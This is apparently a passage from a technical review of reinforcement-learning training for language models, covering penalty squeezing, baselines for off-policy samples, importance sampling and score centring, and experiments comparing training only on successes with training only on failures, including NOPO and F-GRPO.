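In the original three-output policy, A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the squares of these sum to 0.38. B and C together have 0.5, which is more than 0.38, so B gains when C is penalized. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The squares sum to 0.82, but B and C together have only 0.10, so penalizing C now lowers B too. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the probabilities to 0.909, 0.074 and 0.017. B loses more than C does, and A gains what they both lose.

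Ren calls this the *squeezing effect*, a name from earlier work with Danica Sutherland. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most likely other output. If the distribution is flat, all the other outputs gain equally. More of them lose probability as the distribution becomes more peaked and the penalised output becomes rarer. The condition above gives the same pattern, since a peaked distribution has a large sum of squares and a rare output adds little to the left-hand side.

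Intuitively, a gradient step can make an output less likely by lowering its logit or by increasing the total that the softmax divides by. Raising the largest logit increases that total fastest, and this makes the penalised output less likely even when it has almost no probability left.

The squeezing effect helps explain why prolonged training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) often makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. DPO trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the preferred one and the rejected one. According to Ren, the probability that both lose collects on the tokens that were already the most likely, which need not form a good response. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is very unlikely under the model being trained, as it may be in DPO, which often uses responses written in advance by people or other models.

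*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the main cases from the classifier and proposes shrinking the gradient when its target has very low probability. Ren's remedy is to first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when the penalties begin.

### When rewards cancel the squeeze

Most training methods combine penalties with rewards, which can cancel the squeeze. If B gets a weight of +1 and C a weight of −1, their combined effect on the logits is (0, +1, −1), and A's logit doesn't move. The logit of any output not in the batch changes by −p times the sum of the weights, where p is that output's probability. The group-mean and leave-one-out baselines both make the weights for a prompt sum to zero. The squeeze therefore cancels exactly at the first token, where all samples share the same context, provided long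 and short responses count equally.

Later tokens in different responses follow different beginnings. If only one response starts with a particular phrase, and that response is wrong, the token after the phrase gets a penalty with no reward to offset it. Ren argues that such penalties accumulate over long sequences, and tests this on a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random sequences with positive weights made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally long random sequences with negative weights made the predictions more peaked.

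The experiment shows that pairing rewards with penalties doesn't always prevent squeezing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards alone, because all tokens appear equally often in random sequences, so learning to imitate them flattens the model's predictions. In on-policy training, by contrast, the model generates the rewarded sequences, so they reflect its existing preferences.

### Smaller penalties for rare failures

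Another objection to large penalties on rare outputs, which Osband (2026) raises in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, is that they add noise to the direction of the update. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and the policy gives the correct one with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability about 0.001. The score of a wrong answer is about 13 times as long as the score of the correct one. Roughly half of the update from a wrong answer, measured by squared length, is specific to that answer, which the policy was already avoiding.

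Osband's method multiplies each sample's weight by a *gate* between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the advantage and on the *surprisal*, −log p, which is large for unlikely outputs:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage × surprisal))

Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal *delight*. The gate is close to 1 for a rare success, close to 0 for a rare failure, and about one half for anything the policy does often.

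| Sampled output | Probability | Ordinary weight | Gate | Gated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success | 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.91 | +0.45 |
| Common success | 0.90 | +0.5 | 0.51 | +0.26 |
| Common failure | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| Rare failure | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.09 | −0.05 |

For a single question with one correct answer and equally likely wrong ones, Osband proves that the gate leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and reduces the noise around it. With 100 answers and a 10 percent error rate, the average gap between a batch's update direction and the true direction falls by about 99 percent. Large batches also remove this noise, so the gate helps less as batches grow.

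With many questions, the gate does change the expected direction of the update. The ordinary gradient multiplies the score of each question's correct answer by the policy's chance of giving that answer. Two questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore get factors in a ratio of 9 to 1. Supervised training on the correct answers would weight them equally. Without a baseline, the gate reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1. Osband considers this an improvement because it directs more of the learning towards hard questions. Questions that the policy has almost mastered get small updates anyway, because the score of a near-certain answer is close to zero. But the method no longer estimates the gradient of expected reward, and *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes it as deliberately biased.

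Osband tested the method on three kinds of tasks:

- A small network guessed handwritten digits and learned only whether each guess was right. The gate closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradient and supervised training.
- A transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to repeat a sequence backwards. The gated method made fewer errors than REINFORCE, PPO and another rival, and its lead grew with longer sequences and larger vocabularies.
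- On 28 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, it matched or beat the best rival on most tasks and was never the worst.

Smaller penalties seem to be only part of the reason the gate helps. In the digit experiment, it also helped with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, where there are no penalties to reduce. The gain there must come from the changed balance among successes.

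The formula also penalises rare failures less the worse they are. At a probability of 0.01, an advantage of −0.5 gives a gated weight of −0.05, an advantage of −1 gives −0.01, and an advantage of −5 gives practically zero. A very bad output can still lose probability when others gain it, but the method seems a poor fit for tasks where a rare mistake does serious harm.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) describes the limiting case of a sharper gate, which drops every sample with a negative advantage and keeps every sample with a positive one. The baseline then only determines which outputs to reinforce. Osband leaves open whether the ordinary gated method is guaranteed to converge, and whether its benefits carry over to large language models and RLHF.

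## When the samples come from another policy

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged because the policy's scores average to zero over its own outputs. If the samples come from a different policy, the average is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline affects what the model learns, however many samples there are.

Most large training runs are off-policy to some degree. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes how the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. For example, the generating program may store numbers at lower precision or add them in a different order, which changes the rounding.

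Delay is the other common reason that samples come from another policy. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a response at the 99th percentile of length can be more than ten times as long as the median one. If training waits for the longest responses, most of the hardware sits idle. Asynchronous systems like DORA train on whatever has finished, so a long response may come from a policy that is several updates old. The researchers' company, Meituan, used the system on 4,096 accelerators to train a model with about 500 billion parameters. The paper reports an overall speedup of two to four times.

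### Four baselines, four expected updates

Suppose the current policy gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 5, 6 and 7. The samples come from another policy, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average score is each output's sampling probability minus its current probability, or (−0.3, 0, +0.3).

The expected update now has two parts:

expected update = covariance of reward and score + (average reward of the samples − baseline) × average score

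The average reward of these samples is 6.3.

| Baseline | Covariance, for A, B, C | Second part | Expected change in logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | −1.89, 0, +1.89 | −2.15, −0.09, +2.24 |
| 5.7 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | −0.18, 0, +0.18 | −0.44, −0.09, +0.53 |
| 6.3 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 |
| 8 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | +0.51, 0, −0.51 | +0.25, −0.09, −0.16 |

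With on-policy samples, all four baselines would give (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26). With samples from another policy, a baseline of 8 favours the worst output because it gives every sample a negative weight, and C is penalised most often because it is sampled most often.

The second part moves the policy towards the sampling policy if the baseline is below the samples' average reward, and away from it if the baseline is above. Moving towards the sampling policy helps in this example because that policy is better than the current one, but an older copy of the model is usually worse. If the samples come from a policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected update without a baseline is (+0.80, −0.42, −0.38), which makes the worst output more likely. With a baseline of 5.4, the average reward of those samples, the expected update is (−0.28, +0.12, +0.16), which makes that output less likely.

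### Training on old samples

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens if a model keeps training on samples from a fixed policy, with no correction. They prove that if each output has its own logit and the baseline b is below the sampling policy's expected reward, the model ends up at least as good as the sampling policy. Its final probabilities are:

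final probability of y = max(0, q(y) × (R(y) − b) − τ) / (expected reward under q − b)

Here q(y) is the sampling probability of y, and τ is a number, zero or more, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose q is 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C, so that the best output is rare and the expected reward is 5.55:

| Baseline | Final probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
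| 0 | 0.45, 0.49, 0.06 | 5.61 |
| 5 | 0, 0.82, 0.18 | 6.18 |
| 5.4 | 0, 1, 0 | 6.00 |
| 5.55 | 0, 1, 0 | 6.00 |

Developers would then draw new samples from the improved policy and repeat. With a baseline of 5, C's probability doubles relative to B's in each round and passes 90 percent after 7 rounds. Without a baseline, this takes 29 rounds. With a baseline of 5.4, C disappears in the first round and never returns, even though the guarantee of improvement still holds. A low baseline slows training but keeps rare outputs available. The highest safe baseline can be somewhat below the average reward.

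When the baseline equals the average reward, the model converges to the output with the largest q(y) × (R(y) − b), so it can end up producing a common output that is slightly above average instead of a rare excellent one. When the baseline is above the average, the outcome depends on where training starts. In the first example, repeating the update with a baseline of 8 leads to a policy that always produces A.

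Arnal and colleagues tested this on a bandit with 100 arms, where the sampling policy's expected reward was about 0.54. With lower baselines, the final policy still chose among many arms, but once the baseline reached 0.54, it chose only one. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, policies trained with baselines at or above 0.54 stayed stuck on an inferior arm. Baselines just below 0.54 also led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

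They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, refreshing the sampling policy only every 250 steps. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, and the baseline was the mean reward of eight responses plus an offset. Training accuracy tended to improve as a negative offset moved closer to zero. At zero and above, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, sooner with larger offsets. When they repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while seven runs with an offset of −0.1 were more stable.

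The offset adds 0.1 to the weight of every response, right or wrong. This amounts to a little supervised fine-tuning on the sampling policy's own outputs, which keeps the model near that policy. The experiment is convincing evidence about long delays without any correction, but weaker evidence about systems with short delays. Hu and colleagues allow only a few versions of the policy at once, and their training rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training over 100 steps, although learning was somewhat slower with a limit of three than with a limit of one.

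Erring on the low side is the opposite of what Chung and colleagues' results suggest for on-policy bandits, where a low baseline could trap the policy and a high one kept it exploring. The settings differ because penalties on stored samples continue even after the policy has stopped producing those outputs.

### Importance sampling and the cost of capping it

The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy. In the first example, the ratios are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for C. A counts for more because the samples underrepresent it. After this correction, the scores average to zero again, and the expected update is (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26) with any baseline.

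The drawback is noise, because an output that was rare when sampled but has since become likely can have a very large ratio. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the response's ratio is about 21,000. A few such responses can dominate a batch.

Many methods therefore use a separate ratio for each token. This corrects for the two policies' different probabilities of choosing that token, but not for their different probabilities of producing the text before it. Han and Hu point out that the usual improvement guarantee then compares the new policy with the sampling policy. If the sampling policy is worse than the current one, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still make the model worse.

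Developers also cap the ratios, or drop samples whose ratios are extreme. Suppose the cap is 2, so A's ratio falls from 2.5 to 2. The corrected scores now average (−0.05, +0.03, +0.02), so the baseline matters again. Large rewards magnify this small discrepancy. With rewards of 105, 106 and 107 and no baseline, the expected update becomes (−5.60, +3.24, +2.36), and B gains more than C.

### Centring the rewards or the scores

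Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the corrected score instead. This covariance equals the policy gradient when the samples are on-policy, or when the ratios are uncapped and computed for whole responses. With capped ratios it differs from the gradient, but adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change it.

Subtracting the group mean centres the rewards. Marek and Ryabinin introduced *score centring*, which instead centres the scores by subtracting their average under the sampling policy. The table compares the expected updates in the first example.

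| Correction | Baseline 0 | Baseline 5.7 | Baseline 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.15, −0.09, +2.24 | −0.44, −0.09, +0.53 | +0.25, −0.09, −0.16 |
| Full ratios | −0.35, +0.09, +0.26 | −0.35, +0.09, +0.26 | −0.35, +0.09, +0.26 |
| Ratios capped at 2 | −0.60, +0.24, +0.36 | −0.32, +0.07, +0.25 | −0.20, 0.00, +0.20 |
| Score centring | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 | −0.26, −0.09, +0.35 |
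| Capped ratios and score centring | −0.28, +0.05, +0.23 | −0.28, +0.05, +0.23 | −0.28, +0.05, +0.23 |

Score centring makes the baseline irrelevant to the expected update, but doesn't fully recover the correct update. On its own, it lowers the probability of B, whose reward is above the current policy's average of 5.7 but below the samples' average of 6.3. Adding the capped ratios brings the update close to the correct one.

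Whether developers need score centring depends on how they apply the ratios. If they use one ratio per response, subtracting the group's mean reward is enough. The centred rewards sum to zero, so subtracting the same average score from every response changes nothing. Developers can therefore skip computing that average, which would require a sum over all possible responses.

With one ratio per token, the average score depends on the text so far, which differs between responses, so the group mean no longer removes it. Suppose half of the responses to a problem start with a sound approach and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 20 percent of the time, giving a group mean of about 0.5. After a sound start, the average weight is +0.3, which pulls the policy towards the sampling policy's choice of every later token, even those that don't affect the answer.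 After a bad start, it is −0.3, which pushes the policy away from those choices. Without a baseline, the averages would be +0.8 and +0.2, so the group mean only reduces the problem. An exact prediction of the reward at every token would eliminate it, but PPO's extra network only approximates this.

The average score at a single token is a sum over the vocabulary, so it can be computed. Han and Hu recommend score centring whenever developers cap ratios per token. They add that it can replace the group mean and works even with a single response per prompt, but is much noisier if the constant baseline used with it is far from the best one.

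### Small mismatches that build up

Reinforcement learning can fail because of rounding errors, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this difference to whether the sampling policy stays fixed. Suppose the model being trained gives two tokens equal probability, but low precision raises the first token's logit by 0.1 in the program that generates the samples. That program then picks the first token 52.5 percent of the time. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but without a baseline the average update still raises the first token's probability.

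If the sampling policy were fixed, the token's probability would stop rising at 52.5 percent. In an actual run, developers copy the updated parameters back to the generating program, and this puts the token 0.1 ahead again. Its probability can therefore keep rising for as long as training continues.

Marek and Ryabinin tested the explanation by adding a small random offset to the sampling model's parameters while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. When the sampling model never changed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. When they kept updating the sampling model from the trained one, that setup was the least stable, and using the group mean as the baseline was the most stable. Advice about negative weights for stored data can therefore be wrong for a run that keeps updating its sampling model.

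They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with progressively lower precision in the generating program:

- With 8-bit numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems.
- With the model's stored intermediate results cut to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Score centring reached 52 percent and capped ratios 51.
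- In the harshest setting, score centring reached 30 percent, capped ratios 12, and every other method less than 5.

In a separate test on a small model, with the sampling model updated only every 64 steps, score centring worked best when combined with importance sampling. This fits the table above, because the covariance is measured under the wrong distribution when samples are stale.

All of these runs already centred the rewards with group-mean baselines, so the advantage of score centring is additional. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatches deliberately severe to get clear differences in short runs. They expect milder mismatches to cause the same damage over longer runs, but they did not test this. Storing the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position could take 20 terabytes per batch, but storing only those of the 128 most likely tokens was enough. Score centring made runs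 at most about 1 percent longer.

### Adding a penalty to the reward

An earlier approach fixes the baseline and relies on the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, use this penalised reward:

penalised reward = R(y) − β × log(current probability of y / reference probability of y)

The weight is the penalised reward minus its average under the sampling policy. For the best policy under this objective, the penalised reward is the same for every output, so it equals its average and every weight is zero. Training therefore stops at this policy, whichever policy produced the samples. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that this policy is the only optimum, provided that the sampling and reference policies can produce the same outputs.

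They tested the method on a bandit with three arms worth 2.5, 2 and 1, using a fixed dataset in which about 80 percent of the draws were of the worst arm. Their method found the best policy. Without a baseline, the policy got worse during training. The penalised reward at the optimum is about 2.12 for every arm, so without a baseline every sample there has a weight of about +2.12, which pulls the policy towards the worst arm because it makes up most of the data.

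They also tried the policy's own expected reward, without the penalty, as the baseline, and the policy converged to the wrong solution. This baseline is about 2.32 at the optimum, so every sample gets a weight of −0.19 there and pushes the policy away from the data. Including the penalty would make the weights zero at the optimum, so the experiment doesn't rule out every baseline computed from the current policy.

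With two responses per prompt, the method's update has the same form as RLOO's. Arnal and colleagues saw collapse with a group-mean baseline, but they trained without the method's penalty, so nothing stopped the policy from moving further and further. When Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise posts from a fixed dataset, training became unstable when β was too small. With a suitable β, the model earned higher rewards than models trained with DPO or a related method. They used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the result shows that the method raises the reward, but not whether people would prefer the summaries.

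### Mixed and deliberately bad samples

When a batch contains samples from several versions of a policy, a single baseline can't match the average reward of each. Suppose an old version solves a problem 40 percent of the time and a newer one 60 percent. With a shared baseline of 0.5, samples from the old version have an average weight of −0.1 and those from the new version +0.1. The update then pushes the model away from the old version and towards the new one, in addition to favouring correct answers over wrong ones. Separate baselines of 0.4 and 0.6 remove this effect.

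Hu and colleagues' system makes separate baselines practical. It labels each prompt with a policy version and generates the whole response with that version, even if training updates the policy in the meantime. Some other asynchronous systems switch to the new parameters partway through a response, so no single version's average reward is the right comparison. Hu and colleagues still rely on PPO's cap to limit the remaining errors.

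Sometimes developers want to push the model away from the sampling policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) deals with training on deliberately bad samples. When the baseline was the mean reward of those samples, training raised the probability of the less bad ones, and a higher baseline helped. For example, if a model's ordinary responses earn about 5 and two bad samples earn 1 and 2, a mean baseline of 1.5 gives the second sample a weight of +0.5, so training makes it more likely. A baseline of 5 gives the samples weights of −4 and −3, so training pushes the model away from both.

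## What happens when models learn only from successes or only from failures

Training only on correct answers differs from training only on wrong answers by a constant baseline, so the two have the same expected update under plain REINFORCE with fresh samples. In experiments on language models, however, the resulting models behave very differently.

### Mathematics problems with one sign removed

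Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. For each batch, the model answered 1,024 problems eight times each. The positive-only run gave correct answers a weight of +1 and ignored wrong ones, while the negative-only run gave wrong answers a weight of −1 and ignored correct ones. The researchers then sampled 256 answers to every test problem to estimate pass@k.

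| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
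| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

Training only on successes and training only on failures each raised pass@1 on MATH by more than 10 points. The failure-only run, which never reinforced a correct answer, came within a point of GRPO and PPO.

The positive-only and negative-only models differ more at larger k. Zhu and colleagues write that the positive-only model falls below the base model for k above 8, but on MATH it is already below at k = 4, scoring 81.6 against the base model's 83.7. The negative-only model never falls below the base model on MATH, although its lead is gone by k = 128. On the 30-problem AIME exam, the negative-only model leads GRPO by only one problem in pass@256, so the MATH results are more reliable.

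Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It fell quickly in the positive-only run, stayed close to the base model's level in the negative-only run, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. This fits Chung and colleagues' distinction between committal and non-committal updates.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or reason at length first, a mode called thinking. The researchers trained and tested it with thinking off. Negative-only training brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the same model with thinking on. Positive-only training didn't improve the model, and made its pass@k noticeably worse on MATH and on AMC23, another competition. Since the model could already solve these problems with thinking on, the experiment shows only that penalties can bring out an existing ability, not whether they can teach a new one.

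Weighted REINFORCE, the last row of the table, gives correct answers a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. Apart from a scale factor of 1.1, this is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of 0.91. Weighted REINFORCE had the best or joint best pass@k on MATH for k up to 64. It also avoided the noticeable decline in performance that the negative-only run showed when training continued for hundreds of steps.

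### Results on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models, with less encouraging results. They trained for 300 steps on a different set of mathematics problems, DAPO-Math. For comparison, they also trained each model on both successes and failures with DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips groups whose responses all receive the same reward and lets rare tokens gain probability faster.

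| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rises | Reward rises | Reward rises most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pre-trained model | Reward drops sharply, then recovers as the model learns to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates and some outputs become gibberish | Reward rises |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already fine-tuned on worked reasoning | Reasoning gets worse | Reasoning gets worse | Reward rises |

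Only the first model benefited from training on only successes or only failures, and its pass@32 after training on only failures was about the same as with DAPO. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that the earlier finding holds only for certain models.

The two studies also differ in their training data and in the number of update steps per batch. Tang and colleagues took four times as many steps as Zhu and colleagues, so more of their updates used slightly stale samples, which make penalties riskier. Both groups agree that long negative-only runs are risky.

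On the DeepSeek model, positive-only training made responses shorter and negative-only training made them longer. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers favours the most efficient route to them, while penalising wrong answers doesn't encourage brevity. Another possible cause is that every completed response contains a special token marking its end, so positive-only updates always reward stopping and negative-only updates always penalise it. Averaged over many fresh samples, the two kinds of update should have the same effect on stopping, but this may not hold in an actual run.

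The negative-only model did better on held-out problems than the positive-only one, even though its training reward was lower. It also produced more word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training, which Tang and colleagues interpret as discovery of new reasoning paths. But gibberish also counts as new by this measure, and negative-only training sometimes produced it.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both successes and failures, multiplying either the positive or the negative weights by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Larger positive weights made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy and shortened responses, while larger negative weights did the opposite. Validation results were best when positive weights counted half as much as negative ones. Doubling the positive weights had much the same effect as halving the negative ones. This is expected with their optimiser, AdamW, which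 divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the overall scale of the weights has little effect.

A moderate tilt towards penalties has more support than negative-only training. Across five benchmarks, Weighted REINFORCE's average score was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's on all three models. A more selective method did better still by giving extra weight to improbable tokens in correct answers and to probable tokens in wrong ones, which the redistribution formulas suggest should preserve variety. The extra weight starts at a factor of two and disappears after 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.3 with DAPO to 50.8 with either adjustment alone and 53.2 with both. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

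### Other differences between the runs

Removing one sign also changes how many samples a model learns from. If it answers 75 percent of a batch of 8,192 correctly, a positive-only run learns from 6,144 responses and a negative-only run from 2,048. For plain REINFORCE, this affects the noise in the updates but not their average. If all scores have about the same length, the noise from one response is roughly proportional to the average squared weight:

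| Success rate on a problem | Positive-only (+1, 0) | Negative-only (0, −1) | Constant baseline of 0.5 (+0.5, −0.5) | Success rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Negative-only training is therefore least noisy on problems that the model usually solves. It suits MATH well because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 percent of the test problems before any training. It would be much noisier on harder problems, which may be one reason it did worse elsewhere. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because positive-only training also damaged two of the three models that Tang and colleagues tested, even though it has relatively little noise on hard problems.

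The loss that Zhu and colleagues give also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so positive-only and negative-only training no longer have the same expected update. Subtracting 1 from every reward now lowers each response's weight by 1/length, which varies between responses. The two expected updates differ by the gradient of the average of 1/length. Relative to negative-only training, positive-only training therefore favours shorter responses, whether or not they are correct.

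Zhu and colleagues also dropped the penalty for drifting from the original model in the positive-only and negative-only runs, because this worked better, but kept a small penalty for PPO and GRPO. In this respect, comparing positive-only with negative-only training is fairer than comparing either with GRPO.

### When only rejections can be trusted

Some graders are much better at detecting failure than at confirming success. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes two tests may fail a third. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how many of Qwen3-4B's programs were wrong despite passing the public tests. The share was 64.5 percent on TACO and 20.7 percent on CodeContests, both sets of programming problems.

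Their method, NOPO, learns only from rejected answers. The weight of a rejected answer depends on the share of accepted answers in its group:

weight = −(accepted answers / group size) × 2 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is the log-probability of the answer under the current model minus its log-probability under the original model, and β is 0.1. The last factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which addresses the problem of penalties that keep pushing an answer's probability down indefinitely. The factor is 0.54 when d is −10 and 0.01 when d is −50.

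If the tests accept 4 of 16 answers, NOPO starts by giving each rejected answer a weight of −0.25. A group-mean baseline with rewards of 1 and 0 gives rejected answers the same weight. At the start of training, NOPO is therefore the same as subtracting the group mean and discarding the positive weights. A group with no accepted answers has no effect in either case.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming, logic and mathematics problems. The average pass@16 of the smaller model was 46.9 before training, 48.9 with GRPO, 50.7 with Weighted REINFORCE and 52.9 with NOPO. Its results on CodeContests show a trade-off:

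| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO scored more than 10 points higher than NOPO with a single attempt. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 160 of the 239 problems, including 120 of the 122 that the original model could solve. But someone with only a few public tests would struggle to tell which of the 512 programs was correct, so high pass@512 is most useful when a better grader is available after training.

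The results on other problem sets are more convincing than the main results, which come from testing on the training problems, though with a complete set of tests. After training on CodeContests, the smaller model's average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5 with NOPO, 23.3 with GRPO and 23.7 without training. Penalties can preserve useful variety for a while but later destroy the model's ability to write sensible text. Xu and colleagues report that entropy can rise out of control in long runs dominated by penalties, so they used the last checkpoint saved before this happened.

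Scaling penalties by the share of accepted answers seems to help. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same penalties without this scaling gave an average pass@16 of 49.4, compared with 52.1 for NOPO and 48.3 for GRPO. The unscaled version penalises groups with no accepted answers most heavily, even though these groups contain no hint of what the model should do instead.

Individual NOPO updates don't reward wrong programs that happen to pass the tests, which is the usual explanation for NOPO's advantage. On average, however, penalising all failing programs raises the combined probability of all passing programs, including the wrong ones. The advantage must therefore come partly from how each update spreads probability. GRPO, unlike NOPO, reinforces the particular programs that passed. Consistent with this, the share of wrong programs among those that passed on CodeContests rose after GRPO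 but fell from 20.7 to 16.6 percent after NOPO.

### Rare correct answers that the group misses

Training on both signs can also make rare correct answers less likely. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and so changes the policy, but misses a particular rare kind of correct answer:

probability of a miss = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

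N is the group size, μ is the probability of a correct answer, and τ is the probability of a rare correct answer. The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare correct answer. The other two terms subtract the chance that all the answers are correct or all are wrong.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, but only 2 percent use an unusual method. The table gives the probability of a miss in this example and the results Plyusov and colleagues got when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on math problems.

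| Group size | Probability of a miss in the example | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Samples in very small groups often all receive the same reward, which leaves the policy unchanged, while large groups usually include the rare method. Groups of intermediate size are the most likely to reinforce only the common method. Pass@256 was lowest for groups of eight, a common choice, and the original model scored 70.5. The formula fits this pattern but can't predict which group size gives the minimum, because μ and τ vary between problems and change during training.

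The common method takes over partly because sampling can miss the rare one, but even an infinitely large group would favour the common method. In the example, the common method has probability 0.48 and the rare one 0.02. If each method has its own logit, the exact expected update raises the common method's logit 24 times as fast, because the change is proportional to the method's probability.

Plyusov and colleagues' remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies all the weights in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ. With γ at 0.5, the weights shrink to 87 percent of their original size in a group with two correct answers out of eight, and to 35 percent in a group with seven. This reduces the influence of problems that the model already solves reliably. With groups of eight, average pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 38.6 and pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3.

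Smaller updates seem to explain much of this gain. When the researchers lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in the weights, pass@256 on the mathematics benchmarks reached 69.2, most of the way to F-GRPO's 70.3. The lower learning rate helped less on other kinds of tasks, raising pass@256 from 55.9 to 57.9, compared with 63.3 for F-GRPO. Experiments that remove all the positive or all the negative weights need a similar control, because a model that changes less tends to keep more of its original variety.

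Training can also make a model worse at some problems as it improves at others. In a maze task where only one sequence of moves counted as correct, GRPO's pass@k dropped early in training even though there were no alternative solutions to lose. F-GRPO reduced this drop. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't always mean that a model has lost alternative solutions to a problem.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

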